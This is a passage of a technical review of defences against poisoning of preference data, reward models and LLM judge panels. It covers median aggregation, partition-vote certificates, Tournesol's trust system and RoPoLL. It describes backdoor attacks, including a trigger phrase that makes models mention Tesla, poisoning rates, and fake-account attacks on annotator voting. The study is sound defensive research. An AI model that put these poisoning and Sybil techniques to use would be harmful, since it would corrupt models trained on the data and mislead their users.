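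The first term has a more serious problem because its proof relies on a lemma that the median of the annotators' weights approaches their mean as k grows. This is true if preferences are spread symmetrically around the mean, but not in general. Suppose 60% of people give a feature a weight of +1 and 40% give it −4. The mean is −1 and the median is +1, and adding annotators would not bring them closer. The method would push the feature up when lowering it would improve average welfare. The claim that the method converges to the best policy therefore requires the median and mean to agree, in addition to the box.

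### Is the geometric median strategyproof?

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, consider voters who each report a vector and want the result to be as close as possible to their own target. They call a method α-strategyproof if voting honestly never leaves the result more than 1 + α times as far from a voter's target as the best lie would. No finite α works for the geometric median in general. With three voters, one of them extremely far away, honesty can leave the result 1.15 times as far from a voter's target as a lie would, and this ratio has no upper limit when the other votes are almost on a line.

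The result improves when there are many voters whose vectors are drawn independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. The geometric median is then asymptotically α-strategyproof, where α depends on the shape of the distribution. If opinions are spread widely along one issue, the average distance to the votes rises only slowly as the estimate moves along it. A voter can therefore shift the median more easily in that direction, and gains by aiming their pull to exploit this. Let Λ be the ratio of the greatest to the least curvature of the average distance at the median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that α is at least (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1, with equality in two dimensions. The Kantorovich inequality, a standard result about matrices, gives equality in any number of dimensions.

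Suppose annotators are polarised on one issue, which accounts for a share p of their squared distance from the median, with the rest spread evenly over many other features. If all the annotators are about equally far from the median, Λ is about 1/(1 − p).

| Share of squared distance due to one issue | Λ | α |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6% |
| 75% | 4 | 25% |
| 90% | 10 | 74% |
| 99% | 100 | 405% |

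The large values are less alarming than they look, because one voter among k can move the median only by an amount proportional to 1/k. A large ratio is therefore possible only for someone whose target is already very close to the result. In a simulation where 1% of voters shared a target, the gain stayed below 20% even when opinions were about forty times as widely spread in one direction as in the other. A more lasting concern is that the best lie moves a vote towards the polarised issue. If everyone lies this way, the reported opinions become more polarised and lying becomes more attractive.

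Rescaling the features before taking the median can reduce the incentive by weakening pulls along polarised issues, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open how to compute the right scale.

The coordinate-wise median does better than the geometric median on strategyproofness, but it can produce a reward model that no annotator wants. If three annotators have weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which gives every response the same reward. The geometric median gives each feature a weight of one third.

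### Honest disagreement

A median cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest annotator with unusual values, because it uses only the position of each estimate. Suppose half the annotators choose response A 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. Their true score gaps are 2.20 and 0.41, each about 0.9 from the midpoint. More labels reduce the sampling error but not this difference, which becomes part of the honest spread r in the geometric lemma. When annotators disagree, applying the lemma also requires choosing what counts as the true reward, for example the midpoint.

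A random split keeps r small because every subset contains a similar mix of people. Splitting by annotator confines an attacker's data to a few subsets, as in the earlier example with ten malicious annotators out of fifty, but it isolates dissenters in the same way. If thirty of fifty annotators have identical weights, those weights are the geometric median whatever the other twenty want, because each annotator's weights pull on the median with equal force and twenty pulls cannot outweigh thirty.

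One reply is that averaging overrides minorities too. If thirty people give a feature a weight of +1 and twenty give it −1, the mean is +0.2, and a language model that maximises the reward will still do what the majority wants. One extreme annotator can also reverse the sign of the mean. Adding an annotator with a weight of −100 moves the mean to −1.8, while the median stays at +1.

This reply is only partly convincing. In the earlier example, the 40% with a weight of −4 cared much more than the majority, and the mean took that into account while the median did not. The median resists exaggeration by ignoring intensity, so it also ignores intensity that is sincere. The argument about capture is also weaker against a pooled reward model. One annotator among fifty supplies only 2% of the labels, and can dominate the model only on topics where the others supplied few.

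Whether overriding a minority is a fault depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, annotators who provide evidence about some fact, and annotators with authority to decide how the system should behave. In the first two cases, a dissenting annotator may be mistaken, and a median is a reasonable way to limit the effect. In the third, the median outvotes someone who shares the authority to decide.

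Labels alone often do not show which it is. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which concerns the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts, acknowledges that with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could reflect different values or one person misreading the post. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Some disagreement between annotators therefore probably does not reflect different values, and the result of a vote can depend heavily on which annotators are included.

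Keeping several reward models avoids forcing all annotators' preferences into one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that group annotators by demographics or by their answers and train a model for each group. But grouping by answers could give coordinated attackers a reward model of their own.

### Tournesol, a deployed relative

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. Since September 2023 it has used a system called Solidago (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022). Solidago replaced a 2021 algorithm that, according to *Tournesol* (2021), computed individual and global scores together by minimising a single loss. By September 2024, more than 10,000 users had made over 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos.

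Solidago shares the main steps of the defence. It fits scores to each user's comparisons with a generalised Bradley–Terry model, puts the users' scores on a common scale and combines them robustly. The scaling matters because many of Tournesol's scaled scores are more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. But Solidago combines each video's scores separately, as a coordinate-wise median would. It also does not train a language model, and it scores only videos that people have compared, whereas a reward model has to judge new text.

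An ordinary median would be unsafe on such sparse data. If only one person has rated a video, that person's score is the median. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore add a penalty that pulls the result towards zero:

minimise z²/(2L) + |z − x₁| + |z − x₂| + …

where the x's are the scores that users gave the video. This resembles the anchor penalty of Bonnet-Weill and colleagues. No single voter can change the result by more than L. With L = 0.1, the value Tournesol uses, one person can raise an otherwise unrated video from 0 to at most 0.1, and it takes ten people who all give it a score of 1 to bring it to 1. In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, a larger L gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy.

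Tournesol also replaces the median with the 20% quantile, the score that 20% of the voting weight lies below. This favours videos that nearly everyone likes over videos that half the users love and half hate. A minority with just over 20% of the voting weight can keep a video's score low, which protects honest dissenters but also helps attackers who want to suppress a video. Attackers who want to promote one would need about 80% of the voting weight.

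### Fake accounts and annotators with few labels

Giving each annotator one vote is dangerous if one person can easily open many accounts. Suppose fifty honest annotators supply 2,000 labels each, and an attacker opens 51 accounts and submits ten labels from each. The attacker then controls a majority of the estimates with 510 labels, about 0.5% of the total. Splitting by annotator therefore suits a developer who hires identifiable workers much better than one who collects feedback from the public.

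To limit fake accounts, Tournesol fully trusts users whose email address comes from a domain where nobody can easily open many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's, and lets users vouch for others. A trusted user who vouches for ten fake accounts gives them a combined trust of 0.53, where 1 is full trust. A user's vouches can never add more than four times that user's own trust, even if the fake accounts vouch for more fakes in long chains.

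Tournesol still gives accounts without trust a small vote, but limits their combined extra weight on each video to 2 plus a tenth of the trusted weight. If 100 fully trusted users have rated a video, untrusted accounts get at most 12 votes against 100. If only one has, they get up to 2.1 against 1, so fake accounts can outvote the trusted user. Even then, the penalty prevents those 2.1 votes from shifting the score by more than 0.21, or about 21 points on the displayed scale from −100 to 100. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead weights users by how they choose between two models of known quality.

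Honest annotators with few labels cause a different problem. Tournesol's users have made about 19 comparisons each on average, far too few to estimate a user's taste precisely. Solidago therefore weakens the pull of uncertain scores. A score with no uncertainty pulls with a force of 1 at any distance, but a score with an uncertainty of 5 pulls with a force of only 0.1 when it is 0.5 away from the current estimate. Its pull approaches full strength only when the distance is much larger than the uncertainty.

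For language models, even 2,000 labels per person can be too few, because the last layer of LLaMA-7B alone has 4,096 weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues add a small constant to the matrix that measures coverage, which keeps the confidence sets finite but very wide in directions without data.

It is more practical for annotators to share most of the model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of basis rewards from everyone's labels and describes each annotator by their weights on that set. With ten basis rewards, each annotator needs only ten weights. These cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so nobody can claim an extreme preference. But an attacker's labels also help to train the basis rewards, and taking a median of the annotators' weights afterwards does not undo that.

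## Language models trained on twenty parts of a preference dataset

The published experiment closest to this defence is in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, by Mihnea Ghitu and Matthew Wicker. For each of three small open models, OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B (roughly 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters), they trained twenty copies on separate parts of HH-RLHF. Each copy proposes the next token (a word or part of a word), the most popular proposal wins, and all twenty continue from there.

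### The partition certificate

This kind of vote has a guarantee that *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced for image classifiers. Every training example belongs to one subset, so changing one example affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading token to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. A lead of at least 2k + 1 votes therefore survives any k changes to the training data. This guarantee is called a certificate, a proved lower bound on how many examples an attacker must change to alter a given output.

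Suppose thirteen of the twenty models begin an answer with "I", four with "You" and three with "To". "I" leads "You" by nine votes. Four changed examples could at most narrow the vote to 9 to 8, which leaves the first token the same, but a fifth could make "I" lose by 8 to 9. A vote among twenty models can be certified against at most nine changed examples, and only if it is unanimous.

The certificate requires deterministic training, with fixed random seeds and a fixed order of examples. An example's subset must also depend only on its own content, so that inserting one example doesn't move others to different subsets. To choose a subset, Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by m. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, first multiply the values by random weights, which makes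 it harder for an attacker to aim poisoned examples at particular subsets.

If the assignment also depends on the label, flipping a label can move an example from one subset to another and affect two models, so the certificate covers only half as many flips. With preference data, a developer could avoid this by computing the assignment from the prompt and the two responses in alphabetical order, regardless of which one the annotator preferred.

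Like the theorem behind the median posterior, the certificate relies on counting subsets. But it doesn't assume that honest models are close to the truth, or anything else about their errors, so it applies to neural networks without modification. Its guarantee is also more modest, because it only compares the output with what the same procedure would have produced from slightly different data, and both outputs may be wrong.

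### Certified answers and real attacks

Ghitu and Wicker measured how often the first token of an answer was certifiably stable. They also tried a run-off, in which every model chooses between the two leading tokens, so that votes for less popular tokens still count.

| | Simple vote, k = 1 | Simple vote, k = 9 | Run-off, k = 1 | Run-off, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 100% | 62.0% |
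| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 100% | 42.4% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 100% | 53.9% |

The guarantee weakens quickly after the first token. Under the simple vote, the certified part of an answer averaged about six tokens at k = 1 and at most half a token at k = 9.

Stability counts even a harmless change of wording as a failure, so Ghitu and Wicker also certify that a particular harmful token cannot win. In the example above, an opening such as "Sure" has no votes, and an attacker would need seven changes to put it ahead of "I" by 7 to 6. Up to six changes therefore cannot make "Sure" the first token, although five are enough to replace "I" with some other token.

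At k = 9, this kind of certificate held for 26% to 55% of first tokens. A collective version, based on how many of 100 prompts a single attack can corrupt at once, raised the range to 93% to 99%. These higher figures need checking because the printed formula lets the attacker exploit only the models that already vote for the harmful token, while the accompanying proof describes those as the models the attacker cannot exploit.

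Ghitu and Wicker also attacked the models with the PoisonBench method for making a model mention a target such as Tesla. They poisoned about 10% of the comparisons and used the phrase "What do you think?" as the trigger. Attack success is the increase in mentions on prompts with the trigger, relative to a model trained on clean data. The table shows the most successful attack on each pooled model at a sampling temperature of 0.8. Higher temperatures make the choice of tokens more random.

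| | Target | Pooled model | Vote of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 48.9% | 5.7% |
| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 13.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 40.5% | 2.9% |

The vote reduced attack success for all twelve combinations of model and target, and did so at a temperature of 0.25 as well.

### Why the vote worked far beyond its guarantee

The certificate covers at most nine changed examples in the whole dataset, while the attack poisoned 10% of it. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, that would be 10,000, more than a thousand times the certified number. If the poisoned comparisons were spread evenly, they made up about 10% of every subset. The certificate then guaranteed nothing, because every subset could have been corrupted.

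Ghitu and Wicker expected the vote to do better than its worst case, but they did not test why it did. The explanations below are therefore inferences from their results and from other experiments.

Voting may itself suppress the attacker's token. Suppose that each of twenty models independently chooses between the target and one alternative.

| Chance that one model chooses the target | Chance that more than half of them do |
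|---|---|
| 30% | 2% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 60% | 76% |
| 70% | 95% |

Voting makes a token less likely to appear if each model chooses it with a probability below one half, and more likely if the probability is above one half. However, if the honest votes are divided among many tokens, the target can win with less than half of the votes. An answer also has many places where a brand name could appear, so a model may often mention Tesla without being likely to do so at any particular place. If the chance were the same at each of fifty places, a model that mentions Tesla in 49% of its answers would have only a 1.3% chance of doing so at each one, and a vote would almost never select it.

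The low-temperature results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Lowering the temperature also favours a model's most likely token. At 0.25, a token with half the top token's probability is chosen only a sixteenth as often. Yet attack success for Tesla on the pooled OLMo-1B was 34.2% at this temperature, compared with 2.8% for the vote. Twenty identical copies of the pooled model would probably have voted for Tesla nearly as often as the model mentioned it. The subset models must therefore have differed from the pooled model, or from one another, in a way that weakened the attack.

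The subset models probably learned the backdoor less well than the pooled model. Each subset model had a twentieth of the poisoned comparisons and trained for 250 steps, while the pooled model trained for 5,000. Counting repeats, the pooled OLMo-1B processed about 40,000 poisoned comparisons and each subset model about 2,000.

Wang and Feizi observed such an effect in image classifiers and named it poisoning overfitting. Attack success falls when the training set shrinks, even if the poisoned share stays the same, because the model memorises the few poisoned examples without learning a general rule. They point out that without this effect, splitting the data would add no practical robustness beyond the certificate. Their experiments used a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images. They added a black square to 1,281 of them (0.1%) and gave those the attacker's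 label.

| Trigger | Attack success, pooled model | Attack success, vote of sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| Square of 16 × 16 pixels | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Single pixel | 67.4% | 0.4% |

The same defence against the same share of poison stopped one attack almost completely and had no effect on the other. In the single-pixel attack, the number of poisoned images per model seems to matter more than their share. When Wang and Feizi divided 3,843 poisoned images among three subsets, each model received about 1,281 of them, and the attack succeeded 75% of the time. A pooled model with 1,281 poisoned images had a similar rate of 67%. The large square was much easier to learn, and the attack succeeded 83.5% of the time with only about eight poisoned images in each of sixteen subsets.

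Ghitu and Wicker's models resisted poisoning surprisingly well, given the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues, which also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A subset of 5,000 comparisons would have contained about 500 poisoned ones, several times as many as were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. The short training may therefore have mattered more than the small number of examples.

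Measuring attack success on each of the twenty models separately would show how much the vote contributed. If the individual models mention Tesla about as often as the pooled model does, the vote caused the drop in attack success. If they rarely mention it, the smaller training runs caused the drop. Training one subset model for the full 5,000 steps would then separate the effect of fewer examples from that of fewer steps. Ghitu and Wicker report results only for the pooled model and the vote.

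The answer matters for reward models because a median of their scores, unlike a vote, preserves even a weak tendency that all the models share. Using the median would keep any protection that comes from smaller training runs but lose the protection that comes from voting on tokens.

### Accuracy and computing cost

On HH-RLHF, Ghitu and Wicker compared the pooled model and the vote only on attack success and stealth, which measures how little the attack changes answers to prompts without the trigger. They did not measure whether the vote's answers were as helpful or harmless as the pooled model's. High stability can be a sign of poor answers. When the models voted on phrases of five tokens, later phrases were often more stable than earlier ones because the models tended to fall into stock refusals. Ghitu and Wicker attribute part of this effect to how little data each subset contained.

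Their only accuracy figures come from a different task, in which a model must call the right software tool. They divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 subsets of 100 and fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on each. The vote was correct in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The median certificate was 249 changed examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is almost the maximum for 500 models. At least half the test cases must therefore have produced a nearly unanimous vote.

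These results are good given that each model trained on fewer examples than there were tools. But Ghitu and Wicker did not train a model on all 50,000 examples for comparison, so the 67% measures the gain from fine-tuning, not the loss from splitting the data. The certificates also protect correct and incorrect choices equally.

Levine and Feizi's tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, show the loss more clearly. They trained some networks from scratch on each subset. For others, they first learned features from all the images without the labels, then trained only a simple classifier on each subset's labels.

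| Subsets | Images per subset | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy with shared features | Median certified label flips with shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | 89.0% | 392 |

With shared features, using twenty times as many subsets lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Training from scratch did much worse, and its median certificate fell from nine changed images with 50 subsets to five with 250. Wang and Feizi saw a similar loss on ImageNet, where a pooled model reached 52.5% accuracy and a vote of sixteen models trained from scratch reached 18.3%.

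Reward models are more like the classifiers with shared features, since they start from a language model that has already learned to represent text. Splitting the preference labels may therefore reduce their accuracy only slightly, although neither experiment tested this. The guarantee for shared features assumes that the attacker can only flip labels. An attacker who injects new prompts and responses could influence any features that the developer learns from the preference data.

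Splitting need not make training slower, because each model processes only its own subset. Wang and Feizi reduced total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9 by using narrower networks for sixteen subsets. However, using many models takes more computation than using one. In the tool-calling test, one model took 0.3 seconds to produce an answer, while 500 models running in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but require far more hardware.

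Ghitu and Wicker also tried training only the last three of the model's sixteen layers, so that the 500 models could share the rest. This made the vote up to 5.9 times faster but reduced accuracy from 67% to 54% and the median certificate from 249 to 163.

For reward models, the extra computation is needed only during the language model's training, because the finished model runs without them. Sharing layers would reduce this computation too. Twenty reward models that share thirteen of their sixteen layers need 13 + 20 × 3 = 73 layer evaluations to score a response, about 4.6 times as many as a single model and less than a quarter of the 320 that twenty separate models need.

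### Certificates for numerical scores

Reward models output numbers, so we cannot combine them by counting votes for identical outputs. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) solves this problem by taking the ordinary median of the models' predictions and counting how many predictions lie on each side of a threshold.

Suppose an odd number T of subset reward models score one response, and L of the scores are at or below some threshold. The median stays at or below the threshold as long as at least (T + 1)/2 of the scores do. Changing one training example can push at most one score above it, so the median withstands

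R = L − (T + 1)/2

changed examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate this with the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and a threshold of 5.4. Four values are below the threshold, so R = 4 − 3 = 1. Replacing the 2 with an enormous number moves the median from 4 to 5, which is still below 5.4. Replacing the 3 as well moves it to 6.

The same argument limits how far the score can move. With 21 models, the median is the eleventh-ranked score. If k labels change, for any k up to 10, the median still lies between the original scores ranked 11 − k and 11 + k. Five changed labels can therefore move it no further than the original sixth or sixteenth score. The more the models disagree, the wider this range is.

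The certificate also applies to comparisons between two responses. If 17 of 21 reward models score response A above response B, the median score gap still favours A if an attacker changes up to 17 − 11 = 6 labels.

Six labels is very little protection, but the proof works for any unit that affects only one model, not just a label. If 51 annotators each have their own reward model and 46 of the models favour A, the median gap withstands 46 − 26 = 20 dishonest annotators, however many labels each supplies. Together they could control 39% of the data. This guarantee holds for any neural network, but only if the attacker cannot open more accounts.

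Reinforcement learning can amplify even a slight change in the reward, so certifying the reward scores does not certify the language model trained on them. The median of reward models therefore protects only an intermediate step, while a vote on tokens protects the text that a user reads.

### When one false label cannot corrupt a model

The certificates so far assume that one changed example gives the attacker full control of a model. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider this overly pessimistic and show how to certify a larger number of changes if the developer knows how many each model withstands. To reverse the comparison above, an attacker has to corrupt seven of the 17 models that favour A, and would pick the seven easiest. If each of these requires at least 30 false labels, the median withstands 7 × 30 − 1 = 209 false labels instead of six.

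It is hard to prove that a model requires 30. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest retraining it without each example in turn, which shows whether any single deletion could change the result. For a subset of 5,000 labels, this takes 5,001 training runs. Testing every pair of deletions would take another 12.5 million, and the method does not cover insertions.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, follow a single training run instead of retraining. For every weight, they keep a lower and an upper limit, far enough apart to include any value the weight could have reached if an attacker had altered a given number of examples. They use these limits to work out how far the attack could have changed the model's output. The limits are valid but can be very loose, because each step has to allow for the worst case at every earlier step,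 separately for each weight.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that these limits can become useless within a few steps. They calculate the required number of flips exactly for an infinitely wide neural network, which is easier to analyse. With suitable training, such a network's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend on the inputs but not on the labels. For two classes, the attacker's best strategy is to flip the most heavily weighted labels first.

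Suppose the labels favour class A by a total of 10 and the largest contributions are 3, 2 and 1. Flipping a label subtracts twice its contribution, so the total falls from 10 to 4, then to 0, then to −2. The smallest number of flips that changes the prediction is therefore three.

### How many subsets to use

If one false label can corrupt a model, only using more subsets can improve the certificate, and Levine and Feizi used up to 3,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues took each model's own robustness into account and found that they could certify more label flips with fewer subsets. On CIFAR-10, they certified a median of 219 flips with ten subsets and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they certified 356 flips with twelve subsets and only 82 with 1,200.

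The reason is that splitting the dataset weakens a robust model. If each model's resistance to false labels shrinks in proportion to its dataset, an attacker who has to corrupt only half the models needs about half as many false labels as against one model trained on all the data. The earlier calculation gave the same result for attacks that need a fixed share of the labels, and Hammoudeh and Lowd derived the same halving for nearest-neighbour predictors.

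Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that a single model trained on all the data often had higher certified accuracy than any voting ensemble. In a test on two of the MNIST digits, the single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of label flips where the best ensemble, which used ten subsets, had fallen to zero.

These results depend on strong regularisation, a penalty that limits the influence of any single label. With weak regularisation, more subsets gave better certificates. The CIFAR-10 networks took fixed features as input and had no non-linear activation, so they were effectively linear models. The same method could certify a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features if the developer replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with a heavily regularised squared error. For networks of ordinary width, the certificates are only approximate, and a reward model whose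 features change substantially during training may behave differently.

Accuracy limits the number of subsets, m. Wang and Feizi found that a vote is accurate only if the individual models are reasonably accurate, and they suggest choosing m by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs. If a reward model reaches acceptable accuracy with 5,000 labels, 100,000 labels allow about twenty subsets. A developer can find out how many labels a model needs with little compute by training a few models on small fractions of the data before building the ensemble.

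The same ratio appears in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), which proposes that no method can tolerate many more poisoned examples than the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean examples needed for learning. Here that limit would be roughly twenty, and a unanimous vote of twenty models is certified to withstand nine poisoned examples. If the conjecture is right, a better way of combining the models would not raise the worst-case guarantee much. A reward model that learns from fewer labels would help more, because the dataset could then be split into more subsets.

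Below that upper limit, Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend using the fewest subsets that will withstand the largest attack the developer expects. In their tests, on data such as house prices and weather, accuracy was as much as 28% lower with the largest number of subsets than with one model trained on all the data. For preference data, the expected attack should determine how the data is divided as well as the number of subsets. A developer who expects a few dishonest annotators needs enough subsets to isolate them. If false labels are scattered through the whole dataset, Mohgaonkar and colleagues give reason to try a small number of strongly regularised models first, or just one.

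## Panels of language-model judges combined by geometric median

Developers often use language models instead of people to rate responses. Any one model has systematic faults, such as a bias toward long answers, so some developers average the scores of a panel of models. *RoPoLL*, from Amazon Web Services, uses the geometric median instead. Each of N judges rates a response on d attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the panel's rating is the geometric median of the resulting N vectors. This is the same operation as taking the geometric median of scores from reward models trained on disjoint feedback subsets, except that the judges already share a scale because they follow one rubric.

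### Why one judge can ruin an average

RoPoLL uses the contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. A judge's scores usually scatter around the true scores with noise of size σ, but with probability α the judge fails and its scores can be anything. The judges fail and err independently, and α is below one half on average.

When a judge's reply is malformed, the software that extracts the scores records a zero for every attribute. This happened in 0.6% of ratings on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge's rate was 33%.

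One corrupted input can move a mean arbitrarily far, and RoPoLL proves that the mean's average error is also unbounded when a single judge fails only some of the time. If one of N judges fails with probability α, and its scores are off by NB/α in the same direction each time, they are off by NB on average, which moves the panel's mean by B. An attacker can make B arbitrarily large for a panel of any size.

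On a fixed scale, however, the bias is limited. If the software rejects scores outside 0 to 4 and judges fail 30% of the time, the mean is off by at most 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points per attribute. The proof applies more directly to reward models, whose scores usually have no fixed range.

### A judge that answers (0, 5)

RoPoLL prefers the geometric median to the coordinate-wise median because of cases like the following. The true scores are (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5, and a failed judge returns (0, 5). According to RoPoLL, the coordinate-wise median does not treat this answer as an outlier, because each score is possible by itself, while the geometric median gives it less weight because it is 3.54 from the truth.

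That explanation is misleading, because neither median detects anything; both limit how far a single judge can move the result. If two honest judges answer (2.3, 2.3) and (2.7, 2.7), the results are as follows.

| | Panel's rating | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.67, 3.33) | 1.18 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2.3, 2.7) | 0.28 |
| Geometric median | (2.38, 2.62) | 0.16 |

If the honest answers are (2.3, 2.5) and (2.7, 2.5) instead, both medians give (2.3, 2.5).

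A judge pulls with one unit of force on every attribute under the coordinate-wise median, but has only one unit to divide among them under the geometric median. The geometric median should therefore do better when a failed judge is wrong about many attributes, and worse when it is wrong about few. The next table gives the errors for a very large panel in which 30% of the judges return extremely high scores on some of five attributes, assuming that honest judges' errors are independent across attributes.

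| Attributes with false scores | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57σ | 1.09σ |
| 2 | 0.80σ | 1.09σ |
| 3 | 0.98σ | 1.09σ |
| 4 | 1.13σ | 1.09σ |
| 5 | 1.27σ | 1.09σ |

### A floor that more judges cannot lower

The error of a large panel has two parts. The first is ordinary noise, which is about σ√(d/N) for the mean of an honest panel and shrinks as judges are added. The second comes from failed judges and stays however large the panel is. For the geometric median, this floor is roughly

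σ√d × α/(1 − α)

The √d arises because an honest judge's vector is typically σ√d away from the truth, in its own direction. When the median moves a distance D from the truth, the honest judges' pulls mostly cancel, and each contributes only about D/(σ√d) to pulling it back. With more attributes, the median has to move further before the honest judges' combined pull balances that of the failed judges. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that the √d error occurs when all the outliers lie in the same direction. In RoPoLL's simulation of this case, with five attributes, σ = 0.3 and α = 0.3, the geometric median's error levelled off close to the formula's predicted floor of 0.29.

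RoPoLL's theorem is weaker than this description. For a margin β that the user chooses, with α + β below one half, it states that

error ≤ C × σ × (C₁√d + √(log(2(1 − α)/β)/c))

with probability at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2). C is the constant from the geometric lemma, with α + β as the corrupted share, and C₁ and c are fixed numbers. Nothing in the bound on the error shrinks as N grows. An earlier version of the theorem did have a bound proportional to σ√(d/N), which the *RoPoLL* workshop paper calls incorrect. The abstract still describes the upper and lower bounds as matching at that rate.

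The theorem's constants also make its guarantee too weak to use. For 100 judges, five attributes, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, it limits the error to 13.5σ with 86% probability, while a single honest judge is typically off by only 2.2σ. With three judges, the stated probability cannot exceed 31%, even if no judge ever fails.

No method can guarantee an error below a constant times σ(√(d/N) + α/(1 − α)). The second term arises because, when two possible truths are close together, honest scores look so similar under both that failed judges can hide the difference. Even with more judges, there is then no way to tell which truth is correct. The term has no √d because the similarity of the scores depends on the distance between the two truths, not on the number of attributes. The geometric median's error floor is therefore about √d times the unavoidable one, or 2.2 times for five attributes.

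The geometric median has a serious weakness with long vectors. Suppose twenty reward models each score 1,000 responses, and four of them give one response an enormous score. If the other sixteen models' errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the geometric median can overrate that response by about 8σ, whereas an ordinary median of its scores would be off by only about 0.3σ. Developers who combine reward models' outputs by geometric median therefore need to choose carefully how many responses each vector covers.

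### The Tukey median

The Tukey median avoids the √d factor. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any straight cut through it (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The Tukey median is the deepest point, which for a single attribute is the ordinary median. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, bounds its error on Gaussian data by a constant times (√(d/N) + α) when σ = 1 and α is below 1/4. *Improved performance guarantees for Tukey's median* (2024) replaces d with a quantity that is smaller when the errors lie mostly along a few directions.

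The number of possible cuts makes the computation difficult. Cuts through one candidate point can divide 20 judges rating five attributes in about 10,000 ways, which a computer can check easily. With 100 judges and 50 attributes, there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. According to *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), the best known algorithms take time exponential in the number of attributes.

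Fast methods can avoid the geometric median's extra √d, which RoPoLL describes as the trade-off for quick computation. Kamath reviews such methods, the first of them from 2016, with an error floor of about α√(log(1/α)) in any dimension. They look for directions with too much variance, because outliers that shift the mean far also increase the variance in the direction of the shift. However, they need on the order of d/α² inputs, which is about 500 judges for five attributes and α = 0.1, before any constant factor. They therefore cannot replace the geometric median for a panel of three judges or a set of twenty reward models.

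The Tukey median is not a reliable defence here, even with unlimited computing power. If twenty models each score 1,000 responses, their score vectors will almost certainly point in so many different directions that a cut through any weighted average of them can separate one model from the other nineteen. Every weighted average then has the same depth, 1/20, as does a corrupted model's own vector. *Improved performance guarantees for Tukey's median* resolves ties by taking the centre of all the deepest points, which here is the ordinary mean. RoPoLL's claim that the Tukey median withstands corruption of up to half the inputs in any dimension is therefore wrong.

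### Thirteen judges and four kinds of failure

In RoPoLL's experiments, 13 open-weight models with 4 to 675 billion parameters rated 1,000 responses from HelpSteer 2, which has human scores for five attributes, and 1,000 from UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4's scores for four. The third benchmark, HelpSteer 3, has a single score per comparison, so the geometric median is the ordinary median. The workshop paper gives the size of this benchmark as only 100 samples.

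Most comparisons used panels of three judges. The experimenters randomly replaced judges' answers with false ones, at rates from 0% to 50%, and measured the root-mean-square error against the reference scores.

| False answer | Geometric median against the mean | Geometric median against the coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for every attribute | Errors within 0.3 points | Similar |
| Mirror image of the true scores | Errors within 0.3 points | Similar |
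| Lowest or highest score at random for each attribute | Lower error at every rate from 10% | Lower error |
| Random numbers far off the scale | Error 10 to 1,000 times lower | Similar |

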